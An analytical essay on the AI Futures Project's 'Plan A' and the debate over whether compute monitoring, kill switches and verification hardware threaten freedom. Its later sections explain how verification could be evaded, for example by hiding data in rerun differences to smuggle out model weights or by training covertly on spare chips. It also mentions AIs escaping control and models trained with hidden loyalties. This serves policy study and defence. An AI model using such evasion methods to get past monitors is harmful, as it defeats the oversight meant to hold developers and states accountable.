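The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* tells a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other to superintelligence. Large-scale AI research halts for about six months. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume training stronger AIs, under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. If that succeeds, in about 2040 governments give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

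Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles: buy time, publish the research, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible if the deal breaks down. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other countries could see what those companies were doing.

### What the chip rules require

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander lists the rules that critics called Orwellian. He is not neutral, since he contributed some writing to Plan A, though he is not a listed author.

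| Rule | Who must comply | Rung of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the government and accept inspections | Chip factories | 1 (factories and sales) |
| Register, accept inspections, and get permission before reselling | Chip buyers, such as Google | 1, and 2 (chip location) |
| Register, accept inspections, and show strong protection against cyber-attack | Data centres | 2, and 3 (data-centre inspection) |
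| Publish information about training runs, and be able to prove what code is running | Data centres that train AIs | 4 (workloads) |
| Install software that lets either the United States or China halt the chips | Data centres | None |

The shutdown rule would give governments control over the chips, not information about them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that American chips would need a stream of encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Alexander adds that the technology may not be ready in time, so cruder kill switches might be needed instead. The switches address a danger that the slowdown would create. Companies would keep building data centres while the deal held, so if it collapsed, a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Destroying or disabling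 the new chips would put both countries roughly back where they started.

Alexander's account of the training rule is rather mild, mentioning "basic information" such as the size of training runs. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the main scenario, recommends "total research transparency", which would open nearly all AI algorithms, code and documentation to the public. A public database would log everything researchers did on the research machines. Members of the public could buy time on those machines to run their own experiments, although nobody could take the trained models out. Monitoring chips appealed to libertarians partly because it left people and ideas alone, which this rule would not do for AI researchers. But the rule would apply only to work on very large research clusters. Data centres that serve customers would come under separate rules, with some commitments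 not to store what people write.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of enforcing it

Alexander's main argument distinguishes two kinds of harm. A ban on cocaine directly harms people who enjoy cocaine, because they can't get it. Enforcing the ban causes a second kind of harm, which has included no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches, drug-sniffing dogs at airports, and the rise of Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries. He thinks critics who call chip regulation a surveillance state must mean this second kind, since nobody would call slightly more expensive chips a dystopia.

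He guesses that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, so that fall would offset a 5 per cent increase in about seven weeks. 80,000 Hours similarly estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

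These estimates cover paperwork, inspections and equipment, which are the cheaper part of Plan A. The plan would also cap the growth of compute at one doubling a year, through a cap-and-trade scheme in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits. If companies wanted to grow faster, the cap could raise prices far more than the paperwork would. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's answer to a critique by Krier, of Google DeepMind. In the discussion below it, one of the plan's authors calls cap and trade the "maximally libertarian" way to do this kind of regulation, because it relies on markets. The same author concedes that Plan A would involve governments more in AI, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

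Alexander addresses the indirect harm by asking why extra paperwork for chip factories and giant data centres should threaten freedom when paperwork in other industries does not. He recalls a story, whose source he could no longer find, about a Washington insider who kept proposing rules to people in Silicon Valley. They would tell him that only a world dictatorship could enforce them, and he would explain that the government had regulated eggs or milk that way for fifty years.

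### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, draws his main comparison from medicine. The United States closely regulates drugs such as Xanax and Adderall because people can become addicted to them. Factories and pharmacies must register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies must also show that they are secure. Each sale to a patient goes into a database that every doctor in the state can read. These rules cause a lot of aggravation, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, companies still bring out new versions of stimulants such as Adderall, and most people who don't make, sell or take these drugs never notice the rules. Alexander expects chips to be easier to regulate, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them.

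He concludes that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying it is to be in them. The estimate is rough, but the three guesses in a footnote all put the increase as large: his own was from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. However, the scale measures the burden on companies, and surveillance can be heavy even when that burden is light. For example, a telephone company can expose millions of people by handing over its call records, with little extra work.

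In the medicines comparison, the raids Alexander blames on cocaine prohibition and the inspections he finds harmless belong to the same system. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers both cocaine and Xanax, and the Drug Enforcement Administration registers pharmacies and raids dealers. To rely on the comparison, Alexander needs a reason to expect that chip regulation would bring inspections without raids.

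Chip controls differ from drug prohibition in several ways. People can grow or cook illegal drugs in small, hidden places, so the police search those places, but nobody can make an advanced chip in one. Drug prohibition also leaves millions of people wanting something they can't legally buy, and their demand funds the cartels. Under Plan A, people could still use as much AI as they could afford, so few would have a reason to buy a smuggled chip. The likely smugglers would be governments and companies that wanted to train forbidden systems, and they would need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

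Chip controls could also work even if inspectors missed some chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret programme using all the untraced chips, about 1.5 per cent of the total, would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's easy-nukes case, by contrast, the police would have to catch almost everyone. Because a chip authority could tolerate a few missing chips, it would not need to search houses for them.

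But this tolerance may not last. Alexander himself expects chips and algorithms to keep improving until university-grade hardware can train AIs that now need a data centre the size of a city. Once such hardware can train dangerous AIs, he writes, countries that distrust each other will be unable to make a deal, and stopping the trend completely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". He wants AI safety work finished before then. So the comparison with medicines holds only while dangerous training needs a large data centre.

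Other parts of Plan A have no counterpart in pharmacy regulation. The plan goes well beyond chips by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones, heavily monitored by all the countries involved, partly because the same technology that cures cancer could make a biological weapon. American AI chips would also need continual permission from China to keep running, whereas American pharmacies need no such permission to stay open. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that either country could use its shutdown switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from shutting down the chips in both countries.

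Vitalik Buterin sees an advantage in a remote shutdown that stops everyone's chips, because it is much harder to use against selected enemies than one whose owner can exempt himself. The shutdown therefore looks more dangerous to national economies than to dissidents, though calling it ordinary industrial regulation is still an exaggeration.

### Monitoring that people already accept

Alexander also argues that people who object to Plan A already live with much worse surveillance. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich, and he says it would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. Chip buyers already face similar checks under the export conditions of January 2026, and he does not recall any of Plan A's critics objecting to them. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts did try to dismantle financial surveillance, but he says everybody laughed at them.

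He is right that financial monitoring is more intrusive than a chip registry would be. Bank records cover nearly every adult and can reveal where a person travels, worships and sees a doctor. A chip registry would cover chip companies and their customers, and would mostly show how much hardware they own. The comparison is effective against anyone who accepts financial monitoring but calls a chip registry a panopticon. It doesn't answer a libertarian who opposes both, and may even support that position, because financial monitoring shows how much surveillance people will get used to.

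Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader version of the argument in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He does not endorse the plan, but he objects to the technology writer Ramez Naam equating limits on compute with authoritarianism. He argues that free countries restrict people all the time, citing the Covid lockdowns, the two world wars, income reporting for tax, the war on drugs, and the rules on who may provide health care or build a house. He would like to repeal many of these restrictions, but he doesn't think they make the United States, Britain or the European Union authoritarian. He says the same standard should apply to compute.

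Mowshowitz also uses Covid to argue for planning ahead. Hardly anyone in January 2020 would have taken a proposal for months of lockdown seriously, yet governments soon imposed lockdowns, and he thinks more planning would have been extremely valuable. He expects governments that face an AI crisis without a plan to use whatever tools are at hand, which will probably be worse. But he accepts that the argument depends on superintelligence being a real prospect, and says anyone who doesn't expect it should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

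Mowshowitz has a good case against the word "authoritarian" but a weaker one against the fear behind it, because libertarians themselves use several of his examples, including income tax and the war on drugs. A country can accept many such powers and remain a democracy while its citizens lose a good deal of freedom.

### The ban on open-weight models

The drawback Alexander takes most seriously is a ban on new open-weight models, not monitoring. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. After 2030, the United States and China would stop large companies from training new ones, but nobody would search people's computers for the old ones. Alexander calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom".

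Alexander gives two reasons why losing open-weight models under Plan A may be a smaller loss than it seems. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may stop giving them away. Governments may also ban them without Plan A. The US government temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. A company can't enforce safeguards on a model that runs on somebody else's computer. In July 2026, he expected open-weight models to match Fable within six to twelve months.

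The critic on LessWrong replies that open-weight models protect more than the few people who run them at home. A medium-sized company can run one on its own servers, and a small provider can sell access to one with strong promises of privacy. The critic compares this to encryption. If plenty of ordinary people use encryption, the government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. This seems a good argument, but it only works if there are enough users that nobody stands out. Another participant in the thread thought very few people currently run their own models.

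One of Plan A's authors then conceded that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". Another participant objected that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics. The author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought better defences against disease might prevent the worst. If the plan can work without the ban, a libertarian has a strong reason to ask for the ban to be removed. The case for keeping it then rests more on preventing biological weapons and other misuse than on verifying a deal with China.

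### Whether the plan would spread power

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious answer to libertarians is that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than it would be otherwise. It expects humans to lose control of their AIs on the present course, as the AIs become superintelligent. Even if the companies somehow made their AIs reliably do as intended, it expects that a tiny group, or perhaps one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Alexander thinks the winning company might gradually merge with the most ruthless parts of its government. Someone who fears tyranny therefore has to compare Plan A with these outcomes, and not only with the freedom people have today.

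Plan A is supposed to prevent this partly through published research. If every company's methods are public, any company with enough chips can build a comparable AI. Publication should also make it much harder for a developer to train an AI with a hidden loyalty to the company or to a president, because the training would leave a record that outsiders could examine. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food. The ceiling on capability also gives slower companies time to catch up. For 2035, Plan A predicts about ten companies with at least a quarter of the leader's compute, spread over three to six countries. Customers could then leave a company that treated them badly, and people whose government filled its AIs with propaganda might be able to use foreign ones.

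Alexander is less confident, because a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open-weight models and leave out the duty to publish research. He also doubts that foreign AIs would offer much of an escape. He says that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block American users, and that only technically skilled people would get round the block.

His first worry is the more serious one, because the parts of the plan that spread power are also the hardest to enact. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has seen how little companies disclose voluntarily. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she describes preparing a public report on several of them. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss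 all the material. She would welcome full transparency but calls it "a very tall order", because governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects something more limited, based on outside auditors.

The Plan A team accepts that this might happen. In the discussion of the team's reply to Krier, one member writes that total research transparency is not a "load-bearing" part of the plan. That may be true of the deal to slow down AI, which needs only enough openness for each government to check the other. It is much less true of the promise to spread power, because the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* names publication of the core algorithms as the main way for other companies to catch up. With auditors alone, the restrictions could stay largely intact while the protection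 against concentrated power became much weaker.

Publication also carries a risk, because leaked algorithms would help secret projects do more with the chips they had hidden. The supplement roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent if auditors released only filtered reports, and 14 per cent if researchers worked in sealed data centres. Leaks would leave inspectors less able to overlook a few missing chips, and that leeway was one of the best reasons to expect chip enforcement to stay milder than drug enforcement. The authors accept the risk because they think bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. They also hope to slow the discovery of new algorithms.

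The remaining safeguard is that two rival governments would watch each other. American and Chinese monitors would both record how each leading AI was trained, so the two governments would have to collude to hide something from the public. This is a real check that a single world regulator would not provide, but it does much less to restrain a government at home. Chinese inspectors would have good reason to expose a secret American training run, but little reason to object if an American agency began reading Americans' conversations with AI. When the interviewer asked whether transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo replied, "Oh, I don't think it's enough." He hopes that payments to citizens and honest AI advisers would help.

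## The case for monitoring that limits what the monitor can see

Some people think governments may have to check each other's AI work but would not trust any government with the contents of a data centre. They accept verification if the inspector learns whether the operator kept an agreed rule and as little else as possible. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. A country that lets a rival examine its warheads does not want to give away their design, so engineers developed "information barriers". These analyse a warhead's radiation inside a closed system and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

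For AI, supporters of this position propose legal limits on the inspector, and equipment that would make some of those limits physical.

### Legal limits

Sastry and colleagues see serious risks in compute monitoring. A central authority over large stocks of chips would control an increasingly important economic and political resource, and its records would attract people who wanted to steal or misuse them. They propose five safeguards.

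The broadest limit exempts small-scale AI computing and all computing that isn't AI, so ordinary people, universities and start-ups would never come under the rules. Data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. One threshold that Sastry and colleagues cite comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. They say training such a model would have cost at least $100 million, but the hourly price and efficiency they assume give a figure of about $500 million.

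They want regulators to collect as little as possible about computing above the threshold. A cloud company required to identify its largest customers can use records it already keeps, such as how many chip-hours a customer buys and how the chips are networked, without opening the customer's files. Sastry and colleagues also hope for technology that would send the regulator "just a single bit of information", a yes or no on compliance. Collecting less protects customers' personal data and companies' secrets, and leaves less to steal if someone breaks into the regulator's files.

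Supporters of limited monitoring would reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, which is close to Soares's reasoning about insurance. For everything else, governments would rely on fines and lawsuits after the event, which protects the ordinary freedom to act without asking permission first.

They also want regulators to review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. The review protects chip owners from rules that outlast their purpose, a danger libertarians see in emergency powers. But a review can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, and unlike an expiry date, it leaves the rule in force if nobody acts.

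The remaining safeguard is procedural and protects everyone the regulator deals with from the regulator. Legislators would set in law what information officials may demand and from whom. Sastry and colleagues add public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors general, public reports and review by judges.

These limits are sensible, but they work only while legislatures and courts are willing to enforce them. A legislature that wanted more information could lower the threshold or widen the list of permitted questions. Proponents of limited monitoring are therefore interested in equipment that could not collect that information.

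### An argument over unfinished research

In 2023, critics of compute controls said that governments could enforce them only with a global surveillance state. Mowshowitz replied in a post that nobody was proposing one. He argued that governments could track chips with the technology that already locates smartphones, and could design the system to reveal information only when enough chips were gathered in one place to break the rules. Officials who wanted to search a site could apply for a warrant. For monitoring inside data centres, he cited a paper by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that proposed a way to detect large training runs without otherwise compromising users' privacy. Elsewhere in the post, he admitted that he couldn't evaluate such technical claims himself.

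Under Shavit's proposal, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) it was holding. The developer would keep enough records to show how training had produced those weights, and inspectors would compare the records with snapshots from a sample of chips. Officials would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

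A reader objected that Mowshowitz was treating a research project as a finished system. Shavit had written that the paper identified problems researchers still had to solve and did not offer a "shovel-ready solution". He warned that if they couldn't solve them, the design would have to change or promise less. The reader also doubted that a government would choose the privacy-preserving version even if it worked, and thought people should weigh the drawbacks of the system they would actually get.

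Shavit's own description of the paper shows that the reader was right about it. To counter Mowshowitz's denial, the reader also quoted someone in AI policy who thought any plausible future with human-level AI would involve global surveillance, centralised power or both. That is more a forecast than a proposal, so it doesn't refute Mowshowitz, but it shows why his readers were worried.

### Chips that report only agreed facts

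In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) try to fill in the missing engineering with a proposed device called flexHEG. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip, its memory and a small secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. If anyone tried to break in, the device would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses.

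Suppose a rule caps the amount of computation that may go into one model. Training divides the work among thousands of chips, so no single chip has a record of the total. Each secure processor would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result it passed on, recording how much computation had gone into it. The processors could then trace the receipts from the finished model back to the random numbers that training started from, and add them up. The final receipt would show the regulator only whether the total was above or below the cap, without revealing the data, the model or the exact total. A company that uses its chips for simulations could also combine a month's receipts to show that it did no AI work.

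The processor could also enforce the cap by blocking any operation that would exceed it, so the owner would have nothing to report. This version is the most private but also the most controlling, because the owner could no longer break a bad rule and challenge it in court.

In an appendix on government surveillance, Petrie and colleagues point out that the device would go into data-centre chips, not personal computers, that anyone could audit its design, and that it would never send out information without the owner's knowledge. But they concede that governments could in principle use it for "more efficient and effective mass surveillance and control". Their main defence is that a determined government could already do much the same by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and ordering those companies to watch their customers.

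That is true, but only partly reassuring. A government that works through companies needs the cooperation of many employees, some of whom may object or talk to a journalist. Surveillance through a processor attached to every chip would require the cooperation of far fewer people, and surveillance is limited partly by how expensive and difficult it is.

Petrie and colleagues suggest several protections. Law, perhaps even constitutional law, could limit which rules the device may enforce. Multiple parties would have to sign each software update before the chips accepted it. Owners could also have a permanent right to return to a minimal set of rules, which might limit only how many chips can work together. Libertarians would probably find this right the most attractive protection, because it would not depend on anyone's later goodwill. An owner who disliked a new rule could reject it and go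 on using the chips in small clusters, though a company training the largest models could not do this because it needs large clusters.

The same hardware could serve people who want no regulator. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare it to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had travelled. A developer could prove to customers that its model had passed a safety test without handing over the model. Libertarians could welcome this as private certification. But Ammann and Dalrymple also list compute limits and location checks among the hardware's uses, so a government could make the proof compulsory once the hardware was in place.

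The main practical problem is how long it would take to replace existing chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in devices would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the replacement would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034, after the deal in Plan A begins in 2029. Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider adding separate devices to existing chips, which would be quicker, but an attacker could disconnect them more easily.

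### Fingerprints and random checks

Another approach monitors the cables instead of the chips. It relies on hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. An operator can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the data, but can't later pass off different data as the original.

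*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. In the main design, the tap receives the traffic as readable text, already decrypted, but sends the inspector only hashes. It also overwrites the parts of each packet where an operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a hidden message either.

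A glass splitter copies the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator sees exactly what the inspector receives and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The operator therefore does not have to trust the inspector's tap, whereas FlexHEG would require rival governments to trust the same processor.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya combines network taps with random checks in a sealed facility. The paper advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

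### Proving inference without showing the text

Suppose an agreement lets a data centre run existing models but not train new ones, and a customer has asked a chatbot for help with a letter about an illness. Under Cankaya's design, the check would go roughly like this:

1. The request enters the data centre and the reply leaves it. The tap hashes both along with everything else on the cable, without singling them out. The inspector and the operator each store the hashes and record when they arrived.
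2. The operator keeps the readable text and writes a log that says what each batch of hashes represents, such as a reply to a customer.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
4. The operator gives those computers the matching text, the model and the technical settings. The computers hash the text again, and if the operator has altered it, the hashes will not match.
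5. The computers run the model on the customer's request. If the data centre really was answering a customer, the same reply comes out.
6. At least three sets of computers do this separately. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. If they agree, the inspector learns that the sampled hashes passed, and never sees the letter.

Random checks work because a cheat has to escape all of them. If 1 per cent of the log is false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 0.1 per cent is false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance. Sampling also keeps most customers' text out of the sealed facility, although Cankaya still expects software to screen millions of workloads a day.

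So far, the checks show only that the logged traffic came from inference. The data centre might also have trained a model on spare chips and be waiting to smuggle it out. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an explainer for specialists, sets out what might give its author confidence that this kind of checking could slow training substantially. Inspectors would have to do one of three things: account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or cut the capacity for hidden messages in the outputs to below 0.01 per cent. The author knew of no prototype that had reached the required level.

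Memory wipes look especially hard. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a pod, a unit of a few hundred chips, would take tens of minutes, which is longer than the interval between wipes.

A rerun does not always reproduce a model's output exactly, and an operator could hide messages in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with checking, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). In a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The best remedy, and the one where progress looks most encouraging, is to make reruns match exactly, so that any difference is suspicious. Cankaya has reproduced the output of a small model, Qwen3 4B, bit for bit, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that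 makes a frontier model's output reproducible, apparently with little loss of speed.

### What exists so far

By mid-2026, researchers had built or tested several of the parts, but Cankaya's complete system was still on the drawing board.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed chip with a secure processor | In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept for under $5,000 a unit | Full security against a state, which the proof of concept was not supposed to provide |
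| Network tap | Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use ordinary taps, and Cankaya and colleagues simulated theirs in software at about 39 megabits a second | A hardware demonstration at the speed of a real link, often 100,000 megabits a second |
| Exact reruns | A small model reproduced bit for bit | An efficient version for the largest models |
| Memory wipes | Early experiments | A method fast enough to use often |
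| Sealed audit facility | Simpler systems for inspecting warheads | A working facility for AI |

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility. Such a proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. According to Cankaya's overview, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Running the pass itself should take about a second. Proving every request this way would take far too long, but a few hundred random checks might be feasible. Ammann and Dalrymple call methods that use only cryptography "egregiously expensive" for AI, which is one of their reasons for wanting new hardware.

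The research is cheap by the industry's standards. Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that about $30 million over three years, roughly the price of 750 H100s, could produce a mature hardware prototype. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

The cost of installing such systems everywhere is much less certain. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1 to 2 per cent in normal conditions, 5 per cent if regulations required it and perhaps 20 per cent with high-level support. Nobody yet knows whether a system that could withstand a hostile state would meet these targets and limits.

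The field is also still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting, co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, where just over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

The 2023 reader's objection therefore still applies, though it is weaker than it was. Researchers now have fairly detailed designs and some working parts, where before they had a list of open problems. But a government that urgently wanted verification in 2026 could not have bought a privacy-preserving system. It would have had to use inspectors, reporting requirements and restrictions on who may buy chips instead, which Petrie and colleagues consider worse for privacy and freedom. Anyone who expects governments to demand verification eventually has a good reason to want this research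 finished first.

### What the technology cannot limit

Even if all the equipment worked, someone would still have to choose which rule it checks. Cankaya deliberately designs the system so that inspectors could in principle use the same evidence to check almost any rule. The working paper's examples include bans on using AI for fraud, help with weapons and covert influence campaigns. A government could stretch that last category to cover its critics. The sealed computers would then search for people writing leaflets against the government. They would still report only which hashes had failed, but the operator could match those hashes to customers.

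Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, because a cheat can't predict what future tests will detect. But something a customer wrote legally one year might then count against them under a rule that officials adopt the next.

Limiting each answer to a yes or no helps only if someone also limits the number of questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one person from a million. A device can also restrict the form of an answer much more easily than it can check whether the question was legitimate, so the safeguards that Sastry and colleagues want written into law are still necessary.

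The operator also still holds the readable text. Cankaya's design assumes the worst case, in which the operator and the inspector are rival governments, each working with all its domestic companies. It therefore protects an American customer's letter from the Chinese government but not from American officials, who could demand the text from the company with a court order or ask for it quietly.

The system may even make this easier. While the agreement lasts, the operator must be able to produce the text behind any hash the inspector selects. It could regenerate the model's replies, but it would have to store what the customer typed. This conflicts with zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to store users' requests or the answers. Plan A tries to manage the conflict with separate rules for data centres that serve customers. Workers in a monitored data centre would also lose some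 privacy, because Cankaya's design depends on continuously monitoring who enters and which devices they touch.

Finally, privacy technology does not prevent remote shutdown, because a chip that reveals nothing about its owner's work can still stop when its licence runs out. Sastry and colleagues warn that kill switches can create security weaknesses and allow control or manipulation. Under one version of flexHEG, a chip would stop working unless it received a software update every few months. Petrie and Aarne describe a licence that a regulator might renew only after auditors had seen evidence of compliance.

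Requiring several signatures protects less against a shutdown than against new rules. If three of five parties must sign each update, no two of them can impose a rule, but any three can halt the chips by refusing to sign. A right to return to minimal rules, if manufacturers built it in from the start, would prevent a complete shutdown, but only small clusters would keep running.

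## The case that the monitoring apparatus is itself the danger

Privacy equipment can limit what a monitor sees, but people still decide what it looks for, and under most proposals those people work for governments. Opponents of compute monitoring see this as the central problem. They have three worries, which may need separate answers: that a state could misuse the system even if it worked as designed, that the officials in charge could drop its safeguards, and that it would attract people who want to take it over.

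### Misuse by the state

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces nine objections that Krier, of Google DeepMind, made to the plan. The plan's inspections and network taps would let the United States and China catch each other breaking the deal, but one of Krier's objections is that such a system is "designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". Suppose an American agency ordered a licensed data centre to search its customers' conversations for a journalist's sources. The data centre would still be complying with the deal, because it would have trained no forbidden model and hidden no chips.

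Krier also thinks Plan A misjudges where tyranny is likely to come from. It focuses mainly on AI companies, but he says the horrors of the past came more often through the state than through commerce. In his view, taking control away from companies and giving it to governments only changes who holds it. He would consider a strong apparatus if it came with real checks on state power, but he finds the plan's appendix on those checks unpersuasive. Another appendix suggests that courts might serve as a "backstop" when regulators do a bad job, which he calls reinventing judicial review. He also questions whether anyone who expects the Chinese public to see what its regulators are doing, and why, knows how the Chinese state works. He would rather societies proceeded by trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as biological weapons.

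A gap in the plan supports his objection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all computing and how they could destroy it, but says almost nothing about the procedure for deciding what to permit. In the plan's story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AIs that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators think it is fine, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. Without rules for such decisions, it is hard even to say when an official has abused the system. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that openness about research would be an improvement on its own, and that they would gladly adopt a better design.

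Ramez Naam objects to Plan A on principle. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that its proposals violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Because he appeals to their spirit, a court ruling that chip inspections are lawful would not answer his objection. Several parts of the plan do come close to infringing these protections. The ban on new open-weight models would stop companies from publishing models they had made, and the inspections would not require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The plan also proposes a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which is awkward for anyone who cares about free speech, and Plan A itself expresses reservations about that solution.

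When another commenter pointed to the plan's protections against authoritarianism, Naam agreed that it had "anti-authoritarian intent" but called the actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian", and said much of the twentieth century had followed the same pattern. He supports some oversight, such as third-party audits and more transparency. He also says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI was improving explosively and likely to escape control.

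Mowshowitz thinks largely free countries already violate the spirit of those amendments far worse than Plan A would. He also complains that Naam compares the plan with a world in which AI development races ahead and nothing goes badly wrong. Naam wants AI safety in a decentralised, private and free society, but he doesn't explain how to achieve it if AI becomes as capable as the plan assumes. The complaint is fair against someone who accepts the plan's forecast, but Naam doesn't, so their dispute is about the forecast.

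Maxwell Tabarrok, who earlier argued that a world state would itself be a catastrophe, puts the burden of proof on the planners. He would not sacrifice property rights on a large scale, or hand much power to new institutions, without an "extremely clear vision" of both the risks and the solutions, and he doesn't accept wanting time to work out what to do as a sufficient reason. He asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos safe, referring to a powerful model that Anthropic built three years later. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that the plan would scale up quickly to AIs as capable as the best human experts, and pause only then. His reply answers the Mythos example but doesn't meet the burden of proof, because the plan would set up the new institutions years before anyone knew whether the research would succeed.

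### Whether governments already have this power

The Plan A team's main answer to Krier is that he underestimates what the American government can do today. They say it can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. The president can take over a company's production under the Defense Production Act of 1950, or use export controls to block a model's release and cut off the company's revenue. The team asks how Plan A would add to these powers. They say the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what only the American government can see now. If officials block a model today, outsiders cannot check whether it was more dangerous than its competitors. The team argues that officials would find it harder to bully a company if the research were in public view.

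One commenter called this disingenuous because a government that tries to use these powers spends a lot of political capital and may lose in court, so having a power on paper is different from being able to use it freely. Another commenter made a similar point in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. American officials can already compel an AI company to hand over recorded conversations if they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. To get other conversations, they would have to lie to the company about their reasons. Equipment with direct access to the data would remove the need to lie, which the commenter considers a substantial escalation.

 

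Both objections are only forum comments, but they identify a real difference between having a power and being able to use it easily. The Plan A team's point about openness also covers only part of the problem. Publishing how companies train their AIs would show whether a model had a hidden loyalty, but not what an agency had done with customers' records.

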